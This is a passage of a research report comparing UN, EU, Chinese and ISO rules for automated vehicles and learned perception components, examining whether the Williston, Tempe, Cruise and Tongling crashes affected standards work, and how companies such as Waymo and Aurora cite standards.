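Reports of the starting date differ, partly because the two treaties work differently. Under the 1998 Agreement, the vote itself establishes a global technical regulation, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains, so GTR 26 has existed since 24 June 2026. It binds manufacturers only once a country writes it into national law, and a country that declines only has to explain why in writing. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until at least July 2027.

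UN Regulation 185 should take effect around 30 January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 Agreement of the draft on 30 July 2026, and they have six months from that date, rather than from the June vote, to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object. This is very unlikely, because more than half of the parties voted and all of those voted in favour, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Guichard also expected January 2027. The "roughly one month" that UN News gave does not match the timetable for either regulation.

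Authorities will have to start without the official guidance, which WP.29 is due to adopt in March 2027. British officials who reviewed the regulation in September 2026 also found that it has no provision for assessing some of its requirements, and that some of its assessments don't correspond to any requirement.

### What the rules do about artificial intelligence

The drafters intended the rules to be technology-neutral, and the rules appear to leave learned components to the general requirements. Siddartha Khastgir, who leads safe autonomy research at Warwick and contributed to the work, presents this neutrality as a strength in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). The argument for it is the same as for UL 4600's goal-based requirements.

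CLEPA and OICA, the industry associations for suppliers and vehicle makers, responded to the draft GTR of November 2025 with *ADS* (2025), a paper dated 19 December and meant to clarify a statement on the use of AI. The working party, GRVA, approved an amended draft a month later.

GRVA left end-to-end driving for a second phase of work, whose first official meeting is due to open in The Hague on 7 December 2026. In October Japan listed three concerns about end-to-end systems: outsiders can see little of how they reach decisions, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and investigators may not be able to find the root cause of an accident. The last concern also affects the rules already adopted, because in-service monitoring relies on manufacturers being able to learn from a crash. If a company can't tell why its network failed to slow down, it can only add similar examples to the training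 data and test again. Japan proposes to identify the issues, then discuss possible requirements before amending the text.

### How authorities judge a trained model now

Authorities have coped mainly by treating a trained model as one fixed version of the software. The developer finishes training, tests the model and freezes it, and the authority approves a vehicle containing that version. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records GRVA's view, which OICA supported, that a new version of AI software needs approval if it is relevant to type approval.

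With models frozen, the industry saw little need for new rules. CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) held that existing UN regulations still worked for machine learning as carmakers then used it. This position has some merit, because an authority can test emergency braking by driving a car at a dummy pedestrian and seeing whether it stops, whatever software the car runs. But a few dozen successful stops give almost no evidence of whether a detector misses one pedestrian in a thousand or one in a million, and the dummy may resemble the training images more closely than real pedestrians do.

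In the United States, regulators scrutinize vehicles after they are sold. NHTSA's investigation of how Autopilot classified targets is a rare public example of an authority examining what a model had learned. It followed a fatal crash in 2016, when tens of thousands of owners already had the system.

In March 2025 Britain and Germany told WP.29 that manufacturers seeking approval before sale were presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, and that approval authorities and their technical services "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how companies develop them. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025) summarises their proposal. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation similarly wrote in 2026 that no jurisdiction had the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the GTR envisages. The admission by Britain and Germany is stronger evidence because they had no motive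 to make it, whereas the Alliance opposes government review before sale in the United States.

### The UN's separate work on AI

WP.29 received a paper on AI as early as 2018, and GRVA worked on the subject from December 2020. By late 2023, GRVA had a draft resolution with definitions and principles. In January 2024 it relabelled the draft a "guidance document" to reflect the text's immaturity, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). Canada and the European Commission doubted that even a guidance document needed endorsement.

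WP.29 adopted the non-binding paper in June 2024. It recommends validating AI systems before deployment and says that an update must not significantly change a certified function unless certification resumes. It does not give authorities a method for judging whether the validation was good enough.

The British and German proposal of 2025 led to a working group that planned to review existing standards and write guidance on good practice within a year. This proved too ambitious. By April 2026 the group had a catalogue of 23 risks, such as poisoned data and insufficient test coverage, each matched to ISO/PAS 8800 and other frameworks that address it. The regulators were thus using the ISO document within 16 months of its publication. Sweden pointed out in March that authorities would still need to know how to assess the use of AI.

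Members also disagree about how much the document should include. In May 2026 Germany and Japan proposed recommended requirements on datasets, test criteria and thresholds. In June the United States marked parts of the draft as outside the group's remit and bracketed others until it had consulted at home. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the group narrowed its examples to driving functions and asked for more time. WP.29 extended the mandate by a year, and the formal document is now due in June 2027. By then the work will have taken six and a half years from December 2020, twice as long as ISO spent drafting ISO/PAS 8800, and the resulting reference document will not be binding.

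Retraining may become the hardest question. The group's draft describes a retrained model as a new version of the system, which needs fresh validation and assessment before a controlled update. In October 2026 the Netherlands suggested certifying the company's processes for managing data, models and changes, so that each model update wouldn't need re-approval. This would suit a developer that releases a new model every month. However, the authority would have to trust that a good process produces a good model, which isn't guaranteed when a model is retrained.

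### Why the EU AI Act mostly passes cars by

The EU's AI Act (2024) sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including the quality of their training data, their accuracy and their robustness. The Act exempts AI in products covered by certain older laws from nearly all its direct obligations. Those laws include the EU's rules on vehicle type approval and general vehicle safety, so the exemption covers a learned pedestrian detector that controls a car's brakes. Instead, the Act requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components.

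The Act therefore leaves the timing to vehicle law. That may be one reason the EU insisted in 2025 that the UN group's work should not prejudge whether countries later draft binding requirements. In June 2026 BSI and ISO offered the group the future ISO 8800, which they dated to 2029, as a common framework for complying with both the AI Act and later UN rules. If the regulators accept, they could end up waiting for the standard before making binding rules on learned components.

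### Were the rules ahead of the vehicles?

Guichard's remark in 2024 that rules normally come before the roll-out is correct for some kinds of deployment and badly wrong for others.

| Deployment | Rule | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level 3 cars in Japan, first approved in November 2020 | Japan's safety standards, April 2020 | 7 months ahead |
| Automated quadricycles (small four-wheeled vehicles), which the motorcycle industry's members do not yet make | UN Regulation 185, due January 2027 | Ahead |
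| Waymo's public driverless taxis, October 2020 | UN Regulation 185, due January 2027 | 75 months behind |
| Learned detection in Autopilot, October 2015 | A UN, EU or US vehicle rule with detailed requirements for training data | Apparently none after 134 months |
| End-to-end driving, January 2024 | UN provisions specific to it | None after 35 months |

The claim is strongest for automated cars sold in countries with type approval. The EU had its rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022, before Europe had any driverless taxi service on Waymo's scale, and Guichard said in June 2026 that a few manufacturers were ready to use Regulation 185. But in these countries a manufacturer generally can't sell an automated car until a rule allows an authority to approve it, so some of the rules' apparent lead is time that vehicles spent waiting for them.

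Where the law did not require approval in advance, companies deployed driverless vehicles before the rules for them took effect. American and Chinese companies had about 8,000 driverless taxis by the end of 2025, according to the International Energy Agency, more than a year before Regulation 185 takes effect. The regulation won't apply to the American taxis, because the United States is not a party to the 1958 Agreement. China has written its own binding standard, based partly on the GTR draft.

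The claim fails for learned components, because the early rules covered automated driving and left the model's training to the manufacturer. End-to-end driving is likely to repeat the pattern. The second phase of UN work is scheduled to produce interim drafts by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029. The expected start of Regulation 185 was a year after GRVA approved it, so provisions on end-to-end systems could take effect between January 2029 and January 2030, five to six years after Tesla released its system. They would still not cover systems like Tesla's that a driver has to supervise, because the UN deals with driver assistance in separate regulations.

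## China's state-led standards as a comparison of speed

China published a mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems on 30 July 2026, five weeks after the UN vote on GTR 26. The formal project took less than a year, while ISO spent 52 months on ISO/TS 5083, its specification for systems at the same levels of automation. Much of that lead disappears if the work done before the formal Chinese project is included. China was slower than ISO to cover learned components. A Chinese committee approved the country's first national guidance on AI in cars 19 months after ISO published ISO/PAS 8800.

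### Who writes the standards, and to what plan

*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, describes three kinds of Chinese national standard. Mandatory standards have the code GB, and nobody may make, import or sell a product that fails one. Recommended standards have the code GB/T, and guidance documents have the code GB/Z. A company can ignore a GB/T or GB/Z document unless a law, permit or contract refers to it.

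The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees most car standards, a national committee drafts them, and two other state agencies issue them. The committee has 78 members from ministries, carmakers, universities and the state research centre CATARC, which runs its secretariat, according to SESEC's *SAC TC 114 Automotive Opens 6th Term with 15th Five-Year Plan*, a briefing for European companies. *Standards facilates Automous Driving* (Hao, 2024) explains that CATARC also runs the secretariat of China's committee for the UN's WP.29 and follows ISO's work on road vehicles. CATARC, which coordinates the Chinese drafts, therefore sees the UN and ISO drafts early.

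MIIT sets the programme in multi-year plans for "intelligent connected vehicles", a category that includes cars with driver assistance or automated driving. The 2018 plan called for more than 30 standards by 2020 and more than 100 by 2025. The 2023 edition kept the figure of 100 for 2025 and added a target of more than 140 by 2030. These targets put pressure on drafters to finish, but they measure only the number of standards, so one for dashboard symbols counts as much as one for testing perception.

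Each project also has its own deadline. The deadlines in the guide range from 10 to 22 months, compared with 24 or 36 months on ISO's usual tracks.

### Three mandatory standards

| Standard | Project approved | Published | Takes effect | Months from approval to publication | Months from approval to effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data recording for automated driving (GB 44497) | 2021 | August 2024 | January 2026 | 32 to 43 | 49 to 60 |
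| Driver assistance (GB 47955) | September 2025 (inferred) | July 2026 | January 2027 | 10 | 16 |
| Automated driving systems (GB 44721) | September to December 2025 (inferred) | July 2026 | July 2027 | 7 to 10 | 19 to 22 |

China's data-recording standard, whose project number dates from 2021, took about as long to draft as the 39 months ISO needed for ISO/PAS 8800. China published it together with mandatory standards on cybersecurity and software updates, and all three formally took effect on 1 January 2026. Four weeks later, an amendment to the cybersecurity and software update standards set 1 July 2026 as the date they start applying to new vehicle types.

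The official starting date of China's driver-assistance standard makes the work look faster than it was. The project was probably approved around 5 September 2025, since its number is ten below that of a project approved that day, and a complete draft was ready for public comment the same month. *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2025), the National Technical Committee of Auto Standardization's official explanation of the draft, dates the first discussions to January 2024. The drafting group then met nine times in just over a year, and some of its companies spent nine days in Tianjin writing the first full version. In May and June 2025 the committee asked 137 organisations for comments and received 1,764 from 64 of them. Counting from January 2024, the standard took 30 months, three times as long as counting from its probable approval date.

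China's mandatory standard for automated driving systems also drew on earlier work. It will replace a recommended standard that China published in September 2024. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, China had also co-chaired two UN groups, one on functional requirements for automated vehicles and a later one that spent more than two years drafting the global rules. In January 2026 China told the other governments that its national rule built on the UN draft and added more detail.

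China is clearly faster in the last stage. MIIT released the draft for comment on 12 February 2026, according to Internet Info Agency (2026), and the finished standard came out 24 weeks later. ISO 21448 took 17 months to go from the opening of its enquiry ballot, a comparable step, to publication.

China drafted its standards quickly, but they did not cover the technology early. *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* (Li, 2026) reports that by 2026, 70% of new passenger cars sold in China had combined driver assistance (Level 2), and more than 30% had a version that follows a navigation route. The UN had adopted a regulation for combined driver assistance in 2024. MIIT also approved two Level 3 cars in December 2025, 19 months before the mandatory standard for them takes effect. It limited one to 50 kilometres per hour in congestion on certain Chongqing expressways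 and the other to 80 on designated Beijing highways, according to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026). UN Regulation 185 should also take effect five months before its Chinese counterpart.

### What a car must do to pass

The driver-assistance standard deals mostly with the behaviour of the car and its driver. The September 2025 draft, MIIT's *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* (2025), sets a timetable for responding to inattentive drivers in its rules for the most capable systems. If the driver looks away while the car is travelling faster than 10 kilometres per hour, the car must give a warning within five seconds, a stronger one within three more, and an order to take control within another five. If the driver still does not respond, the car must start bringing itself to a stop within ten more seconds, which is at most 23 seconds after the driver looked away.

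The draft also has track tests for these systems. In one, testers place a child-sized target five metres beyond the point where the car should finish changing lanes, and the car must not hit it. But the car attempts each test only once, so a car that would hit the target in one attempt out of ten has a 90% chance of passing. According to the explanation of the draft, a car also passes if its separate emergency braking system prevents the collision, so a pass may not be evidence that the driver-assistance system's own detector works.

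The road test lasts 72 hours on motorways and expressways, and another 72 on other roads if the system works there. By the same arithmetic as for miles without a death, 72 hours without a failure shows with 95% confidence only that the system fails less than once every 24 hours on average. The draft also lets testers accept some failures during this test. If a requirement is one that a system need only aim to meet, they can accept a failure with an outside cause after checking the manufacturer's documents.

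The hardest part for a trained detector to meet is probably a 27-page annex on functional safety and SOTIF. According to the official explanation, it assigns safety goals and ASILs to particular hazards, and sets acceptance criteria and validation targets for SOTIF. ISO leaves these decisions to each developer. A Chinese carmaker therefore can't set itself an easier target than its competitors, which is an advantage over the voluntary standards.

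The annex does not appear to extend this to how developers train a model. Manufacturers must submit ten documents to the testing organisation, including a hazard analysis, an outline of the software architecture and the results of SOTIF validation. None of the ten is specifically about training data and, judging by their titles, neither is any of the draft's 12 clauses or six annexes. A poor detector could still fail on its validation results, but an assessor who wanted to know whether the training images included enough pedestrians at night would have no dedicated requirement to cite. The final text may differ in detail from the draft.

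Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the standard has the same human benchmark and the same three kinds of test as the UN rules, and that outside organisations run the confirmatory tests. A manufacturer might have to defend its training data when assessors review its safety documents, but the published summaries list no separate requirements for training data or model validation.

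### China's documents on trained models

China has started to address machine-learning components directly, but so far only in guidance and recommended standards. In July 2026 the subcommittee for intelligent connected vehicles approved three guidance documents, on assessing large language models in cars, on AI platforms, and on applying AI. They were the first automotive AI projects to be formally approved, according to SESEC's *New National Guidelines Set Framework for Automotive AI and Electric Vehicles*. The third document includes principles for safety assurance, ethics and privacy.

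Six more drafts followed on 10 November 2026, with comments due by 10 December. One covers the development of end-to-end models and another the testing of driving systems built on them, and both came 30 months after XPeng released its system. The UN group expects its first interim drafts by January 2028, and ISO has not yet registered a part of ISO 8800 for any particular AI method. China may well be first on this subject, but the documents will be GB/Z guidance, so a carmaker could ignore them and still sell its cars.

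In 2023 the China Society of Automotive Engineers, an industry body, issued two voluntary standards on the SOTIF of perception systems, at least a year before ISO/PAS 8800 came out. One covers describing triggering conditions, and the other covers testing passenger cars.

The online guide, current to 21 November 2026, lists no Chinese version of ISO/PAS 8800, either published or in preparation. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the guide includes only some supporting standards and its compiler, who used language models to prepare it, warns that it is not authoritative. Even if none exists, that would be normal 23 months after ISO published the original.

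| ISO document | Chinese version | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 26262, second edition (December 2018) | GB/T 34590 (2022) | 3 to 4 years |
| ISO/SAE 21434 on cybersecurity (2021) | GB/T 46194 (October 2025) | About 4 years |
| ISO 21448 (June 2022) | GB/T 43267 (2023) | 7 to 18 months |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) | None found | At least 23 months |

The delay affects regulation more than it affects large carmakers, which can use the ISO text directly. The driver-assistance draft refers to the Chinese versions of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, but its drafters had no equivalent Chinese text on trained models to cite because ISO/PAS 8800 had no national version.

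### Why China's drafting is faster

The ministry's deadlines probably help. In April 2026 its vice minister, Xin Guobin, asked the committee to speed up standards for autonomous driving and automotive AI. But Chinese projects also run late. One on software-update engineering had 12 months from August 2025 but was still awaiting approval in November 2026. The authorities have suspended three others, on driverless transport services and the training of safety operators.

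China also needs fewer parties to agree, because a single government decides on a Chinese standard, while dozens of national bodies vote on an ISO one. The 1,764 comments suggest that companies still had many points to dispute. Standards can also be written quickly without state control. The panel behind UL 4600 published its first edition within 24 months of the first discussion, six months less than China took for its driver-assistance standard.

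Borrowing from existing rules seems to explain more of the difference. The driver-assistance group spent its first months going through UN Regulation 171 clause by clause, separating requirements it could turn into measured tests from those that needed a document review. It took other material from a UN steering regulation and two recommended Chinese standards. Work on automated driving could start from the UN draft. The UN had no comparable text on training data to copy. ISO has had one since December 2024, but China has usually taken years to adopt ISO documents.

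The subject of the Chinese standards also made them easier to write. A committee can agree on how many seconds a driver may look away and measure it with a camera and a clock. Nobody has a similarly simple test for whether a training set is good enough. China has no binding standard on trained models, which would be the fairest comparison with ISO/PAS 8800.

### What the speed costs

Foreign companies have less influence over the result. SESEC notes that the national committee includes only a few joint ventures, such as FAW-Toyota and SAIC-Volkswagen, and advises European firms to get involved while China is still writing the rules, to avoid trouble complying later. MIIT also leaves little time for late objections. It often allows about two months for comments on a first draft, but gave only about a week for the final drafts on driver assistance and automated driving, according to Internet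 Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026) and LexisNexis' *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026).

Publishing standards quickly also means rewriting them more often. A company that designed a car to the 2024 recommended standard for automated driving will have to meet the mandatory standard that replaces it less than three years later. This burdens manufacturers, but may be worth accepting when the technology changes as fast as it did between 2024 and 2026.

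Detailed tests have another drawback for learned components, because once the scenes are public, a developer can add thousands of similar ones to the training data. The car may then pass without getting much better at detecting children elsewhere. This would be easier to catch if developers had to show where their training data came from and keep it separate from the test data. ISO/PAS 8800 already treats the independence of datasets as a safety property, so China could borrow that as well.

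## Whether crashes sped up the writing of standards

China approved its driver-assistance standard in June 2026, 15 months after a Xiaomi car crashed and killed three people. The driver had taken over from the assistance system seconds before the crash. The crash did not prompt the standard, because the drafters had started work 14 months earlier.

A crash can start a standards project, speed it up or change its content. Four well-known crashes each led authorities to act within weeks. Their effect on standards committees is much harder to find, and the best evidence is for changes in content.

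### Williston, May 2016

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot drove under a lorry trailer that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The car was travelling at 74 mph, and neither its collision warning nor its emergency braking activated. The camera's classifier relied on images of the backs of vehicles, not the sides of trailers.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes but cannot make rules, focused on the driver. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) lists the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods.

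Tesla changed Autopilot after the crash, and NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without a recall. That September the NTSB sent recommendations to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA, six carmakers and two trade associations, but none to a standards committee.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data. The sensors first detected her about 350 feet ahead, 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

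| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
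| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The changing labels disrupted path prediction because Uber had designed the software to discard an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. With no history to show that the woman was moving, the software treated her as stationary. If a label lasted long enough, the software assumed she would move as such objects usually do, which for a vehicle or bicycle meant continuing along its lane. Neither prediction put her in front of the car until the last moments.

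Classifying her correctly as a pedestrian might not have saved her, because the software did not treat crossing the road as a likely goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared and had also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44 mph has to start braking about 2.1 seconds before it reaches someone to stop in time. The software could still have stopped the car 2.5 seconds before impact, but it predicted that the pedestrian would stay in the next lane. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried about false alarms. The car hit her at about 39 mph.

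Volvo built the car with its own emergency braking system, but this was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the woman's movements, its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensor performance.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was that the supervising employee was distracted by her phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The company had no safety division, had cut each test car's crew from two people to one, and rarely checked its recordings of operators.

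Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. Uber resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. Its revised software kept an object's history when the object's label changed, allowed for people crossing the road anywhere, and no longer suppressed emergency braking.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries.

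The public account comes mainly from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by lawyers and one by the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines them into a single timeline. The taxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because a machine-learning model predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. The software then predicted paths for her and the other car that would lead to a collision, but it did not consider that the two might collide. Immediate braking when she landed in the taxi's lane would have avoided hitting her, but the software sent the braking command half a second later.

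The taxi's software then wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The taxi set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping, although one of its cameras showed the pedestrian's legs throughout. Reuters' *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* (2024) reports that an error about the car's location also contributed.

Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, and Uber's system had reported no sensor or system failure in Tempe. Both crashes therefore involved the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers.

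The immediate consequences mostly concerned disclosure. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of not telling it about the dragging. According to the lawyers' report, which Cruise (2024) filed with another state regulator, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise intended officials to learn of the dragging from a video, but connection problems probably kept some of them from seeing it properly, and nobody at Cruise mentioned the dragging. The company later recalled its vehicles and cut 24% of its workforce. Neither report made recommendations on safety engineering, so a standards committee would have had to work out the engineering lessons itself, as Koopman did.

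### Tongling, March 2025

Less public information is available about the Xiaomi crash. *China* (Valiyathara, 2025) reports that an SU7 electric car crashed on a motorway near Tongling, in Anhui province, on 29 March 2025, killing three university students. *China drafts new rules after assisted-driving system crash* (Profit, 2025) says the driver had taken over from the assistance system only seconds before the crash. Xiaomi said the car had reached a section closed for roadworks. The authorities do not appear to have published a technical investigation, so outsiders cannot tell how well the car's perception worked.

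Within three weeks, MIIT told carmakers to stop describing Level 2 systems as "autonomous driving", to test software updates rigorously and to seek approval for them (Caixin Global, *State reins in autonomous driving hype after deadly crash*, 2025). In August, MIIT and the market regulator proposed stricter rules on recalls, updates and marketing (CGTN, 2025). The draft of the mandatory driver-assistance standard followed in September.

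### Did a crash start, speed up or change a standard?

| Document or group | Crash | Started it? | Sped it up? | Changed its content? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/PAS 21448 | Williston | Possible | No sign | Possible |
| ISO/PAS 21448 | Tempe | No | No sign | Possible |
| UL 4600 | Tempe | Possible | No sign | Plausible, through Uber |
| Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium | Tempe | Possible | Unknown | Probable |
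| US crash-reporting order | Williston and Tempe | Possible, but slow | No sign | Possible |
| China's driver-assistance standard | Tongling | No | Plausible | Possible in parts |

The drafting of the Chinese standard is the best documented. The drafting group held its ninth meeting on 12 and 13 March 2025, about two weeks before the Xiaomi crash, and produced version 0.8 of the text. The background account in the official explanation from the National Technical Committee of Auto Standardization mentions a series of accidents caused by weak systems and by misuse, but doesn't name the Xiaomi crash.

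The group did work faster after the crash. It had previously met about every seven weeks, but in April some of its members spent nine days writing the first complete draft. The crash may have prompted that session, but the session would also have been a normal next step for a group with a nearly finished text. Without a timetable from before the crash, we cannot tell how much time the crash saved, if any.

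Much of the content that looks like a response to the crash predates it. In November 2024, the group discussed how to detect drivers who look away and how soon to warn them. However, the explanation lists typical accidents among the sources for its track tests, and in one of those tests the car approaches roadworks. The explanation gives no date for that test or for the rule that locks out drivers who repeatedly stop paying attention, so the drafters could have added either one because of the crash.

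There is a stronger case that the Xiaomi crash started a project on car door handles. Bloomberg's *Xiaomi Driver Death Fuels China Push For New EV Door Design* (2025) reports that Chinese regulators began drafting new requirements for them after the crash. It is much easier for a committee to specify that a door must open from outside than to specify adequate perception.

The Tempe crash can't have prompted work on ISO 21448, because a working draft of the 2019 version already existed in February 2017. The Williston crash could have, since it happened nine months before that draft. The 2019 version covered foreseeable misuse and was mainly for driver assistance, which fits what the NTSB found at Williston. But engineers had been pointing out the gap in ISO 26262 since at least 2012, so the committee had reason to begin without a crash.

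The ISO 26262 committee was working on the standard's second edition when the Williston and Tempe crashes happened. The project still fell behind schedule, and machine learning was not among the edition's main changes.

The talk that led to UL 4600 took place 39 days after the Tempe crash. A speaker on self-driving vehicles would almost certainly have discussed the crash that month, so it may well have helped start the project. But the standard did not address how Uber supervised its tests, which the NTSB criticised most. The NTSB noted in 2019 that UL 4600 was for production vehicles and would probably not include comprehensive guidance on testing. It also expected the standard to be approved by the end of that year, and UL published it three months after that.

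Uber's response to the Tempe crash is a more convincing link between the crash and UL 4600. The company set up an independent safety department under experienced managers. It then published its safety case framework, and its head of safety joined the panel that wrote the standard. If the crash had not forced Uber to rebuild its safety work, the panel might have had less material to use. The San Francisco crash had no comparable effect. Koopman analysed it in detail, but no new edition of UL 4600 has appeared in the 38 months since the crash.

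The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's first best practice is the closest match in content to a crash. The consortium formed 13 months after the Tempe crash, and the document covered choosing and training the people who supervise test cars. The consortium published it in the same month that the NTSB adopted its report on Tempe, so it cannot have been waiting for the NTSB's recommendations. The crash probably determined which subject the consortium covered first, but SAE had already issued guidance on that subject in 2015.

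NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes in June 2021, 61 months after the Williston crash and 39 after Tempe. The delay makes it hard to call the order a direct response to either crash, though Williston may have influenced its content, since the NTSB had raised the lack of safety data on automated vehicles in 2017. After Tempe, the NTSB instead asked NHTSA to require and evaluate a safety self-assessment from every company testing on public roads. The order was in force by the time of the San Francisco crash, and the legal scholar Smith (2024) notes that Cruise's 30-day report to NHTSA did mention the dragging.

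### Why regulators reacted faster

Authorities took between 8 and 52 days to respond to the four crashes. NHTSA was the slowest, opening its Williston investigation on 28 June 2016. The authorities could move quickly because they used existing powers, usually against a single company. A standards committee has to write text that applies to every manufacturer and get it through a vote.

The best evidence that a crash changed a written document also comes from a public authority. Pennsylvania published guidance on testing automated vehicles in July 2018, four months after the Tempe crash. Members of the task force that worked on it told the NTSB that the crash and Uber's way of testing had significantly influenced the text. The state had set up the task force in June 2016, so the crash changed the content of a project already under way.

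Regulators did not always follow a quick order with a lasting rule. Arizona suspended Uber's testing within days, but 20 months later the state had not changed its requirements, and other companies could still test as Uber had. The rules that followed the four crashes dealt mainly with supervision, marketing, software updates and disclosure. None set detailed requirements for training data, although NHTSA had described a limitation of Autopilot's training images as early as January 2017.

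The NTSB addressed its Tempe recommendations to NHTSA, Arizona, Uber and the association of state vehicle administrators. Again, it addressed none to a standards committee. Committee members could read the reports, but nobody had formally asked them to respond.

### Other causes and missing records

Four crashes are too few to estimate an average effect, and these four are famous partly because authorities reacted to them. Each also happened while other pressures for standards were growing. Caixin Global's *China drafts rule to disable assisted driving systems for inattentive drivers* (2025) reports that 63% of new cars sold in China between January and July 2025 had assisted driving. The ministry had planned standards for these systems since at least 2023, and The Star's *China drafts rules for driver assistance systems to boost safety* (2025) reports that the government issued guidelines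 in February 2025, a month before the crash. Any of these pressures could have produced a mandatory standard by 2026 even without the crash.

Crashes may also slow the writing of standards. Uber stopped road tests for nine months after Tempe, and Cruise lost many of its leaders and almost a quarter of its staff. Engineers who might have helped draft standards had more urgent work or no longer had jobs in the industry. A company facing lawsuits may also be less willing to share what it knows with competitors on a committee. These effects are plausible but would be nearly invisible in the public record, which shows when projects started and finished but not the work that members postponed. Committee minutes could help settle this if they recorded planned ballot dates before and after each crash.

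## Whether the standards are used after publication

Companies that build automated vehicles often name the standards in public but rarely claim to conform to them, which would mean meeting every applicable requirement. More often they claim alignment, which can mean as little as borrowing a definition. By August 2026, assessment bodies had announced at least four certificates for ISO/PAS 8800. Three cover a company's processes, one covers a chip component for encrypting data, and none covers a trained model.

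### What the driverless companies claim

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020 without fully committing to any published standard. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, released that month, calls ISO 26262 "not a perfect fit" for a Level 4 system, because analysing individual parts may reveal less than analysing how they interact. It describes the company's safety analyses as "consistent with, but not dependent on" SOTIF principles. It describes UL 4600 but does not claim that Waymo follows it.

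By 2023 Waymo was using the standards' vocabulary. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) takes its definition of a safety case from UL 4600, of risk from ISO 26262 and of an acceptance criterion from ISO 21448. The paper explains how Waymo builds its safety case but does not include the case itself, so readers cannot check the case against any of the three standards.

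Waymo (2025) later announced that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited how it manages its safety case. The auditors read policy documents, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme followed a best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, of which Waymo is a member, and ISO 15026-2, a general standard for assurance arguments. The announcement doesn't mention UL 4600 or ISO/PAS 8800. Waymo may still use them, because slides by Victor (2021) list the company's "engagement in PAS 8800" three years before ISO published it.

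Aurora, which began regular driverless lorry deliveries in Texas in May 2025, is similarly careful in its claims. Its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that Aurora's processes draw from ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and that Aurora has internally assessed its conformance to standards from several other bodies. Outsiders have only the company's word for the result of that assessment. The report calls UL 4600 "applicable to self-driving technology", which is weaker than claiming to meet it. TÜV SÜD audited Aurora too, but only its safety management system, which covers things like how staff report hazards and who decides on risks. Aurora started the service after completing its own safety case. Government Technology reports that Amy Witherite, a Texas lawyer and traffic safety expert, was concerned that the safety report lacked specific details.

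Aurora's report describes work on training data that resembles what ISO/PAS 8800 requires. The company's lorries rarely encounter a person lying in a motorway lane, so it stages such scenes on a test track, with the pedestrian in various positions, and trains its software on the recordings. A dataset without those scenes would be incomplete by the standard's criteria. A company can therefore do some of what a standard requires without mentioning the standard.

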